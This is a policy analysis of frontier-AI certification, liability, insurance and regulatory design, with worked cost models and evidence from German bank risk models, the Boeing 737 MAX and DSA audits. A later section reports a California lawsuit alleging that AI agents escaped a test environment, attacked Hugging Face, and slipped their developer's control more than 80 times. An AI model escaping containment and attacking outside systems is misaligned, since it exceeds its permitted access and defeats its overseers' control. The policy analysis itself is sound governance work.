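Even a certifier that doesn't fear dismissal needs a reason to invest in good tests. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of regulatory markets to examine which payments would encourage that investment.

In the model, AI companies race to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. Each private regulator chooses to be thorough or lax, and a thorough one loses 1 unit for each company it oversees. A thorough regulator has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, and a lax one never catches any. The regulator usually slows a company it catches to half the speed of a safe one. Companies can see how thorough their regulator is before they decide whether to be safe. Over time, regulators and companies copy whichever strategies earn the most.

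Bova and colleagues compared two ways for government to pay regulators. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator, but government takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

The bounty, which the government pays only when a regulator catches unsafe behavior, fails because companies adapt to oversight. A company with a thorough regulator behaves safely, so the regulator catches nothing and earns no bounty. The table shows what a regulator earns for each company that behaves safely only under thorough oversight, when the government payment is 1.2 units.

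| | Thorough regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty incentive | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, regulators learn to be lax and companies to be unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, a thorough regulator keeps its payment because its clients act safely, while a lax one must return it. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 in this example. Many regulators then choose to be thorough where safety matters most, although some still gradually become lax once companies are reliably safe.

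The vigilant incentive depends on government discovering what a lax regulator missed. In the model, it always does. If government discovers only a share q of the misses, a lax regulator expects to keep 1.2 × (1 − q), and being thorough pays better only if q is above 83 percent. Raising the payment to 2 would lower that threshold to 50 percent, but no government can be confident of finding even half of the dangers that a frontier AI certifier overlooks.

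Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that regulates companies directly and detects unsafe behaviour equally well. Direct regulation deterred more recklessness, but it also slowed companies when the benefits of speed outweighed the risk. The market avoided much of this overregulation because private regulators stopped investing where they couldn't change companies' behaviour. This advantage is small for catastrophic risks, because in the model overregulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough.

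The model leaves out the problem that the Gujarat experiment tried to solve. It matches each company with a regulator, so companies can't shop for a lenient one, and it doesn't include collusion or bribery. Bova and colleagues suspect that many private regulators would be harder to capture than a single public one, but a developer that can choose its certifier only has to capture one.

### Mandatory insurance instead of a certifier

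*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 essay published by AI Frontiers and the research institute LawAI, argues that developers in independent verification organization (IVO) schemes would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, giving the certifiers a financial reason to lower their standards. The essay proposes that the law instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurers who assess the risk have their own money at stake.

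The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but a lenient insurer that misjudged the developer would have to pay for the damage. LawAI also describes how insurers come to act as private regulators. An insurer that helps its customers reduce their risks can charge lower premiums and win more business. Once it has sold a policy, it also saves money whenever it prevents an accident. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that record how people drive.

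This addresses the conflict of interest better than a licence alone, but the insurer has a financial interest in safety only up to the limit of its policy. If a policy covers up to $1 billion, the insurer pays $1 billion whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to demand a safeguard that would reduce the damage from $50 billion to $5 billion. The insurer also has little to lose if the law protects a certified developer from most liability claims.

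### Pricing a risk without precedent

Car insurers set their premiums using records of millions of accidents, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. If an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim is between 0.01 and 1 percent, the fair premium could be anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million.

Competition among insurers makes this worse. Suppose four insurers estimate the annual chance of a claim at 0.02, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 percent. The developer will buy from the one with the lowest estimate, for about $200,000 a year. If the true chance is 0.3 percent, that insurer should have charged $3 million, but it has a 97 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. It would look well run for most of that time and see little reason to demand expensive safeguards, so the developer would have found a lenient judge even though the insurer was honest.

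Insurers also know too little about the companies they would cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk without building the means to verify and reduce it. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that outsiders have no independent way to tell a frontier developer with excellent safety practices from one with mediocre practices.

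Insurers would therefore need certifiers too. But an insurer that might have to pay for a mistake has a reason to hire a strict certifier, so mandatory insurance could improve certification even if it couldn't replace it. However, if no insurer were willing to offer the required cover, the mandate would amount to a ban on frontier development, imposed by insurers rather than legislators.

Trout (2024) tries to get around the limits of private insurers by having government act as the insurer and charge each large developer according to its risk. Government could reward safer developers directly, and it has far more money than any insurance company. But it would have to estimate the risk itself, which takes the same expertise as certifying the developer. Trout also concedes that even governments are judgment-proof against existential risks, since nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

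AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a regular return, much like an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the investors lose their money and the fund pays out. Regulators could require developers to keep a minimum amount of this cover. The money would be there even if the developer went bankrupt, and the price of the bonds would give the public a rough estimate of the risk, though it would still be a guess. Investors who bought small shares of a bond would have little reason to inspect a developer's laboratory.

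Insurance suits harms that happen often enough for insurers to learn from the claims, such as AI agents deleting customers' files or leaking their data. For catastrophes, a certifier that the regulator assigns and pays from a levy seems better, because it can check whether a developer's safeguards work without knowing the odds of disaster.

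## What reduced liability does to the incentive for care

A developer that might have to pay damages has a financial reason to be careful. A certificate that reduces its liability weakens that reason, so the public is safer only if the certifier demands more care than the developer would otherwise have taken.

### When to use liability, regulation or both

In Shavell's 1984 model, a company decides how much to spend on care by minimising

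x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is the company's spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, q is the chance that the victims sue, h is the harm and y is the value of the company's assets. The expression min(h, y) captures the judgment-proof problem, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

A regulator can require more care, but in the model it can't tell how much harm each company could do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous ones.

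If victims always sue and companies can always pay in full, liability alone works best, because each company knows its own risk. Otherwise, combining liability and a regulatory standard is usually best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies exceed it. If that fear is weak enough, no company exceeds the standard, and liability has no added effect.

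Shavell gives an example with companies that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without liability, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and face a 90 percent chance of a lawsuit, the best standard falls to $70, and most companies spend more than that. If they have $60,000 in assets and face a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit, the best standard is again $86.12, and no company spends more than that.

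In this model, a company that meets the standard still pays for any harm it causes. The low standard is safe only because liability remains in force, so a legislature that reduces liability should make the standard stricter.

### A certificate in numbers

Suppose a frontier developer's model could cause a disaster costing $100 billion. With no spending on care, the chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year, and each additional $20 million of care removes about 63 percent of the remaining chance. With x in millions of dollars,

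p(x) = 0.01 × exp(−x/20)

The developer has $20 billion in assets (W), and the harm (H) is $100 billion. L is the share of liability that the developer keeps, so L is 1 without a certificate. It minimises

x + p(x) × L × min(H, W)

This is strict liability, because the developer pays whenever the disaster happens.

The best level of care is the point where another $1 million of spending prevents $1 million of expected harm. For society, which bears the full $100 billion loss, that happens when 50 × exp(−x/20) = 1, where x is annual spending in millions of dollars. This gives x = 20 × ln 50, or about $78 million a year. The developer can lose only $20 billion, so 10 replaces 50 in the equation and its best level of spending is 20 × ln 10, or about $46 million a year.

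| Situation | Care per year | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm per year | Developer's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no certificate | $46 million | 0.10 percent | $100 million | $66 million |
| Certificate requires $60 million, L = 0.25 | $60 million | 0.05 percent | $50 million | $62.5 million |
| Certificate requires $60 million, L = 1 | $60 million | 0.05 percent | $50 million | $70 million |
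| Certificate requires $20 million, L = 0.25 | $20 million | 0.37 percent | $368 million | $38 million |
| Socially best care, full liability | $78 million | 0.02 percent | $20 million | $82 million |

If certification is voluntary, the developer compares its cost with the $66 million it would pay without a certificate. A certificate that requires $60 million of care but leaves full liability in place would cost $70 million, so the developer refuses it. If the same certificate removes three-quarters of its liability, the developer accepts it, and the expected harm is halved. Removing about 40 percent of its liability would be enough for the developer to accept.

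A certificate that requires only $20 million of care saves the developer about $28 million a year but more than triples the expected harm, so the public would be better off with no scheme.

With L at 0.25, the scheme improves safety only if the certifier requires between $46 million and $64 million of care. Below that range, the developer takes less care than it would without a certificate, and above it the developer stays out of the scheme. Even complete immunity couldn't persuade the developer to spend more than $66 million on care, because going without a certificate costs it only that much. A voluntary scheme therefore can't reach the socially best level of care in this example.

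The range also depends on a developer's assets. A developer with $100 billion would spend $78 million on care under full liability, because it could pay for the whole disaster. If it could get the certificate that requires $60 million, it would join the scheme and spend $18 million less on care. The certificate would therefore make this developer more dangerous, even though it would make a poorer one safer.

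This analysis assumes that developers know the risk. A developer that puts the initial chance of disaster at 0.1 percent when it is actually 1 percent would spend nothing on care, even under full liability. It would also refuse the certificate, because it would value its entire liability at only $20 million a year. Regulation becomes more attractive when Shavell extends the model to companies that underestimate a danger the regulator understands. Developers' overconfidence is therefore a strong reason to make certification compulsory.

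### Uncertainty about what a court will require

A clear negligence standard works much like a certificate that grants immunity, except that a court applies it after the harm. But nobody knows how much care a court would expect from a frontier developer.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, analysed how companies respond to uncertainty about the legal standard of care. Extra care makes an accident less likely and makes a court less likely to blame the company if one happens. When the standard is nearly certain, a little extra care almost eliminates the chance of blame, so companies tend to take more care than they should. They tend to take too little when the standard is very uncertain, because a little extra care then barely changes the chance of blame.

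The developer in the example would react in the same way. If courts are equally likely to require $58 million or $62 million of care, it spends $62 million to be sure of avoiding liability. If they are equally likely to require $30 million or $90 million, the average is still $60 million, but the developer spends only $32 million and accepts an even chance of liability if the disaster happens.

A regulatory minimum can correct this. Kolstad and colleagues assume that companies expect courts to require at least as much care as the regulator does. If the regulator sets a minimum of $40 million, the developer with the very uncertain standard concludes that a court would require $90 million. That is more than it is willing to spend, so it now expects to be liable for any disaster and raises its spending on care to $46 million. Because liability can push companies above the minimum, the best minimum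 is lower than the socially best level of care. Where companies are already too cautious, a minimum can make things worse.

Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a technology whose legal standard was very uncertain, and the standard for frontier AI is now similarly uncertain. Their analysis supports adding regulation to liability for such a technology, but it assumes that liability stays in force.

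### If certification is compulsory

If the law requires $60 million of care, the developer in the example spends $60 million whether it keeps all of its liability or only a quarter. The only effect of reducing liability is to save the developer about $7.5 million a year in expected damages, which its victims would otherwise have received. The regulator could also require $78 million of care, the socially best amount, which no voluntary offer could achieve.

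Lawmakers would need a reason to reduce liability other than attracting developers. One possible reason is to encourage candour, since a developer may write a vaguer risk assessment if it expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read it to a jury. But lawmakers could address that problem more directly by keeping the assessment out of court while letting victims prove the same facts from test logs and witnesses.

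Predictability is a better reason to reduce liability, because developers and their insurers can plan more easily if they know in advance how much care is enough. But a detailed public standard would provide much of that benefit even if courts could still find a certified developer negligent, for example because it knew of a danger that the certifier had missed.

The remaining reason to limit developers' liability is that they might then stop opposing a mandatory scheme, and a flawed law could be better than none. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much protection developers demand and whether others then turn against the bill, as the trial lawyers did in California.

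Reduced liability also weakens the incentive to take care in ways the certifier can't observe. Suppose the certified developer could halve its remaining risk by spending another $3 million on investigating odd test results, which it could ignore without any outsider noticing. With full liability, the developer would do the work because it would save about $5 million a year in expected damages. With a quarter of the liability, it would save only $1.2 million and wouldn't do the work, even though the work would prevent $25 million of expected harm. Since certifiers can see only part of what a developer does, this may be the most serious drawback of reducing liability in exchange for certification.

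The bargain can also weaken care over harms the certifier never examined. Suppose the same developer's model could cause a different accident costing $10 billion, which the developer could pay in full, and that spending lowers this risk in the same way. Under full liability, the developer spends about $32 million, the best amount for society. If it keeps only a quarter of its liability, it spends $4.5 million and the accident becomes four times as likely. Limiting the reduction in liability to the risks the certifier checked, as Connecticut's pilot does, would avoid this.

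### The case for stricter liability

Law professor Gabriel Weil would strengthen liability rather than reduce it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that courts judge negligence too narrowly. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. If the developer ran the tests and a criminal then bypassed the safeguards to run a huge scam, the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

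Weil would therefore apply the strict liability that already covers people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Best practices may not be good enough, because nobody has worked out how to make AI systems safe. Sometimes the responsible choice is to wait for better techniques, and a developer has more reason to wait if it must pay for harm even when it followed current practice. The same argument counts against a certificate that protects developers from liability if they follow current practice.

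Strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, since the developer in the example spends $46 million instead of $78 million. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the catastrophic risk as well as the actual damage.

In the example, a disaster would cost $80 billion more than the developer could pay. Suppose 100 near misses occur for every disaster, and care reduces both in the same proportion. Punitive damages of $800 million for each near miss would cover the shortfall and raise the developer's spending on care to $78 million. With only two near misses per disaster, each award would have to be $40 billion, twice what the developer owns. Weil acknowledges this limit and says that if near misses prove rare, it may be necessary to consider requiring approval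 before release, as for drugs.

Courts would struggle to apply the idea. A jury would have to estimate how close a minor accident came to being a disaster, which even specialists can't do well. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory award will rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $5 million of damage, an award of $800 million would be 160 times the damage. A legislature might do better to set large fines for defined kinds of near miss.

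In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model bill that state legislatures could adopt. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

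The bill adds up deaths, injuries and property damage over twelve months, so it would cover some harms that California's SB 53 misses because they don't arise from a single incident. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, and the bill contains no compliance defence. If one frontier developer built on another's model, victims could collect the full damages from either. A developer that released its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if somebody else had modified the model.

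The Future of Life Institute would exempt independent distributors, operators and users from liability under the bill and void contracts that make them cover a frontier developer's damages. Scherer, by contrast, would make distributors and operators of uncertified systems liable too. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that developers use such contracts to shift responsibility to smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. It also argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

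That last argument is strong, and strict liability directly addresses it. But the bill applies mainly after a catastrophe, when the developer is least likely to be able to pay. It doesn't require insurance or provide for punitive damages after near misses, so it would have less effect on care than its language suggests.

### The risk of losing useful products

Opponents fear that liability will keep useful products off the market. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers all had some protection from liability. It warns that tort liability could bring the dynamism of the software industry "to a dramatic halt". These examples suggest that the protection led to innovation, but they don't prove it, because legislators may have protected technologies that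 they already considered promising.

Weil replies that liability would slow a product down only if its expected harm began to rival its benefits, which is when society should want caution. This assumes that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits. Suppose a product would earn its developer $64 million a year before the costs of care and liability, and bring other people $500 million in benefits. Under full liability, the developer would face costs of $66 million and cancel the product. With the certificate, the developer's costs would be $62.5 million and it would go ahead. Society would then gain $564 million in benefits, while care and expected harm would total about $110 million.

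*Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) presents a formal model in which companies can't capture all the benefits of their activity, government can't subsidise them, and both courts and regulators sometimes misjudge which companies need precautions. A company with a safe design may then stay out of the market because a court might wrongly hold it liable. A regulator can prevent this by examining the design first and granting a safe harbour, which protects the company from later claims.

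Whether the safe harbour should be complete depends on what happens when the regulator makes a mistake. If the activity is worth having even when a dangerous company takes no precautions, the best policy is to remove liability entirely. Otherwise it is better to keep liability but lower the damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection from liability might be efficient for vaccines and other medicines but not for airplanes.

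Frontier AI fits this model only partly. In the model, the safe harbour goes to companies that the regulator thinks don't need extra precautions, whereas a certified frontier developer would receive protection because it had taken them. The model also leaves out the judgment-proof problem. And it assumes that society gains more from a release than the developer does, whereas a developer racing to beat its rivals may gain more than society.

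The sums in the example would hardly matter to a developer with billions of dollars in revenue. Fear of liability is more likely to discourage small companies, or products that attract constant minor claims, than to stop a leading developer from releasing its main model. This is a stronger reason to exempt small companies or limit minor claims than to protect the largest developers against catastrophic claims.

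### What victims would receive

Damages also compensate victims. After the $100 billion disaster, victims would receive 20 cents for each dollar of loss under full liability, because the developer has only $20 billion. If the certificate cut the developer's payment to a quarter of that, they would receive 5 cents. Both amounts are far too small, so liability is a poor way to compensate the victims of the worst disasters.

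The developer could easily pay for all the damage from a $100 million accident, but under the certificate it would pay $25 million and the victims would bear the other $75 million. The victims didn't negotiate this bargain, and many of them might never have used the developer's products.

Lawmakers could pay victims from a fund instead, as Scherer proposed for some cases. But if every developer paid the same levy, taking care would save a developer nothing, so the fund would compensate victims without restoring the incentive for care. A levy based on risk would keep some of the incentive, if anyone could estimate the risk. Money also can't fully compensate for death. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that when victims receive only partial compensation, a negligence rule alone is inefficient and the best policy may combine it with safety standards.

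In October 2026, a US House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The state alleges public nuisance and unfair competition. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, it asks the court to impose civil penalties and order OpenAI to change its practices, but it doesn't seek damages for victims.

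California's complaint against OpenAI calls the two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was strictly controlled. OpenAI replied that the complaint "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The state still has to prove its allegations.

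Cases like this one can influence a developer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe. The state sued over an attack that fell far short of one, and a court could order better monitoring before anything worse happens. Reducing private damages wouldn't necessarily affect such a case. Connecticut's pilot, for example, keeps a developer's verification out of state enforcement actions.

A certifier that compared OpenAI's internal policies with its actual tests might have found the problems before July. If it had missed them, OpenAI could have cited the certificate as evidence that it had acted reasonably, which would have made the state's case harder to prove.

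California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. Fear of liability might explain the refusal. If so, a promise of confidentiality might have produced a fuller account, but so might a law requiring OpenAI to report every incident. Lawmakers could get that information without taking away victims' right to sue.

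### The September dispute over a liability exemption

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026 that government shouldn't give the AI labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He said the best way to guarantee safety is for AI's creators to be liable for what they build (quoted in Bracken 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

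The companies' request that month seems to have concerned antitrust liability, which competitors can face if they agree to limit what they produce. Days earlier, Amodei had published an essay that called on AI companies to slow down and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as one for an antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. Such an exemption wouldn't stop someone from suing over harm caused by a model.

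By September 20, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under antitrust law, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company wouldn't wait for a waiver.

Bessent's suspicion had some basis, because OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI, as Bracken notes. But an exemption that lets developers discuss safety could help them agree to take more care, while one that protects them from injury claims gives each of them less reason to do so.

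Bessent repeated the accusation on television the following week, as Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. Bessent imagined a lab warning of a 10 percent chance of an "extinction-level event" and then asking the government to remove its liability. Refusing such a request makes sense for harms that a company could pay for, but it would do little to prevent extinction, because no company could be made to pay damages afterward.

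## Evidence from industries where firms assess their own risks

Frontier developers have assessed their risks under a legal duty for little more than a year, but banks, factories and aircraft makers have done so for much longer, with mixed results. German banks understated their risks where this saved them money. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX badly underrated the danger of a system that later brought down two planes and killed 346 people. American factories that had to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals released less of them. Laws on online platforms and anti-terrorism products resemble the AI proposals more closely, but there is little evidence that either has made anyone safer.

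### German banks' risk models

Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Riskier loans require more capital. Since 2007, the international Basel II rules have allowed large banks to use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. For a loan to a company, the most important estimate is the probability of default, the chance that the company will fail to repay within a year.

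A low risk estimate saves a bank money immediately. Under the older standard approach, a German bank needed €800,000 of capital for an unsecured €10 million loan to a company without a credit rating, whatever it thought of the borrower. A bank using its own model needed only about €519,000 if it estimated the probability of default at 0.38 percent, the median estimate.

Supervisors examined each model before approving it, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, far too many for a supervisor to follow closely.

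Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the estimates of the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach, using loans from 2008 to 2012. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years each bank's estimates determined how much capital it had to hold for some loans but not yet for others. Some companies borrowed from two of these banks, one with an approved model and one with a model still awaiting approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default in the same year, so their estimates should have been about equal.

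The estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they determined the bank's capital. Companies whose loans came under approved models defaulted slightly more often than the others, although the banks had rated them safer. The error was largest for the loans the banks rated safest.

| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital required by the estimate, per €100 lent | Capital required by actual defaults, per €100 lent |
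|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | About 9 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 percent | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1 percent | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1 percent | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

(The capital figures are for the unsecured part of a loan.)

Behn and colleagues calculate that with accurate estimates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76 percent more than they had to hold.

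The period included a recession, which could make any honest forecast look too optimistic. But the same banks' estimates for loans whose models were still awaiting approval were about right in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards. They also charged higher interest on loans under approved models, an average of 8.8 percent against 7.9 percent for the others, which suggests they knew these loans were risky.

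Banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from doing so. Banks with little spare capital gave lower risk estimates for the same company than those with plenty, and so did banks that earned most of their income from lending.

Behn and colleagues found that, by 2010, banks' estimates fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. They don't allege fraud, and banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans once a model won approval. One possible reason for the larger shortfall in new lending is that banks stopped entering negative information into their models when it was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. An AI regulator could similarly approve a sound method of assessment that becomes less reliable once a certificate depends on the result.

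### How bank regulators responded

The European Central Bank, which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, started a review of their risk models in 2016. It carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 problems, according to ECB (2021). Its binding orders increased the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which their capital requirements depend, by about €275 billion, or 12 percent for the models it investigated. This shows that a regulator with enough experts and legal power can correct firms' models, but the review took about five years.

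Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, point out that banks' results still varied too much after the review. They defend a second remedy, the "output floor" that regulators agreed in 2017. A bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas give, however favourable its own models are. If a bank's models produce 76 and the standard formulas produce 140, the bank must use 101.5, which is 72.5 percent of 140. It still gains from having models, but would gain nothing by lowering its estimates further.

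The EU is phasing in the floor until 2030, and banks are lobbying to soften it. An American proposal from March 2026 would go further and stop the largest banks from using their own models for most credit risk.

### Pollution plans in fourteen states

In the 1990s, 14 American states, including Massachusetts, adopted laws that made factories study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk. A good plan generally did not bring a factory a permit or protection from lawsuits. It might save the factory money on chemicals and waste disposal, but only if the analysis was right, so the factory had little reason to deceive itself.

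Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, compared changes at just over 31,000 factories in states with and without laws requiring them to plan how to prevent pollution. Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by using a different chemical. The extra reduction in releases was about 30 percent, but it lasted only around six years. A likely explanation is that factories found the cheap improvements in their first few plans and had few left to find.

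Another study, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 facilities for 16 years and found a smaller reduction of 11 to 15 percent. Both studies found a reduction, which matters more here than its exact size.

Both studies rely on figures that the factories reported themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* explains that when regulators monitor more closely, reported releases can rise or fall, depending on whether the regulators can verify the reports. Factories may discover uncounted pollution when they start measuring properly, or they may leave some out to look clean. Bennear therefore examined whether the planning laws led factories to report on fewer chemicals. States that adopted the laws may also have been more serious about pollution in other ways, which would exaggerate the apparent benefit of planning.

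Even so, this is the best evidence that a duty to analyse and plan can change what firms do. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash still doubt that such rules could be the mainstay of environmental protection. A temporary improvement in the safety of AI models would be worth much less than a temporary drop in pollution, because the models' capabilities will keep growing after the improvement fades.

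### The flight-control system of the 737 MAX

An aircraft manufacturer can't sell a new model in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The agency delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who represent the FAA while the manufacturer pays their salaries.

Boeing had much to gain from a quick and favourable result. It was losing orders to Airbus's new A320neo. It also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed that training.

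The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In its safety assessment, Boeing had to consider what would happen if the software did this by mistake. It assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds, and therefore rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". A catastrophic rating would have required a design in which no single fault could cause the failure, but MCAS relied on one sensor at a time.

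Boeing already had evidence against its assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, the time FAA guidance allowed. In a simulator session in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA, and neither did several Boeing employees who represented the agency and knew about the test.

In 2016, Boeing changed its MCAS software so that it could move the 737 MAX's horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known about it. The FAA certified the plane on March 8, 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

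In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight until the crew lost control. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the inquiry also found conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who represented the FAA, production pressure, a culture of concealment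 and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but other official inquiries also criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots and the FAA's incomplete knowledge of the flight-control software MCAS.

Delegation alone doesn't explain the failure, because the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, and American passenger airlines had no fatal crash between early 2009 and early 2018. Delegation probably works better for familiar parts, where years of flights have exposed bad assumptions. MCAS was new to the 737, its safety depended on a guess about how pilots would behave, and the engineers who could have challenged that guess didn't know how powerful the system had become. AI developers often have to make similar guesses about people, such as whether staff will notice a misbehaving agent in time.

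### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

Platforms and search engines covered by the Digital Services Act must assess their systemic risks at least once a year and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. A platform can still be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover after a favourable audit. But a platform that finds a serious risk must act on it, perhaps by changing features that keep people watching, so it can save money by finding fewer serious risks.

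Nineteen companies published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that in some cases the auditor judged the platform against benchmarks the platform had defined itself. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the first assessments and audits mostly failed to properly consider how a platform's design contributes to risk. They also gave few details about their data and methods, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a safeguard had worked.

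Later rounds haven't fixed this. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), written by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, finds five major gaps in the assessments from 2023 to 2025 and concludes that the assessments are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which examines risks to elections, calls for indicators that would let outsiders verify whether mitigations work. These advocacy groups want stricter rules, but their complaint is specific, and a platform could easily disprove it by publishing the numbers.

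Auditors sometimes criticise their clients. KPMG compared reports on 21 platforms and two search engines in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) and found that the duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions. This is probably because those duties are easier to check. An auditor can find out, for example, whether a platform explained to users why it removed their posts.

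X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than most, including about duties that the European Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) reports that X then hired a different auditor, BDO. X may have had other reasons for the change, but the law allowed it to drop a strict auditor. Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat was meant to solve this problem.

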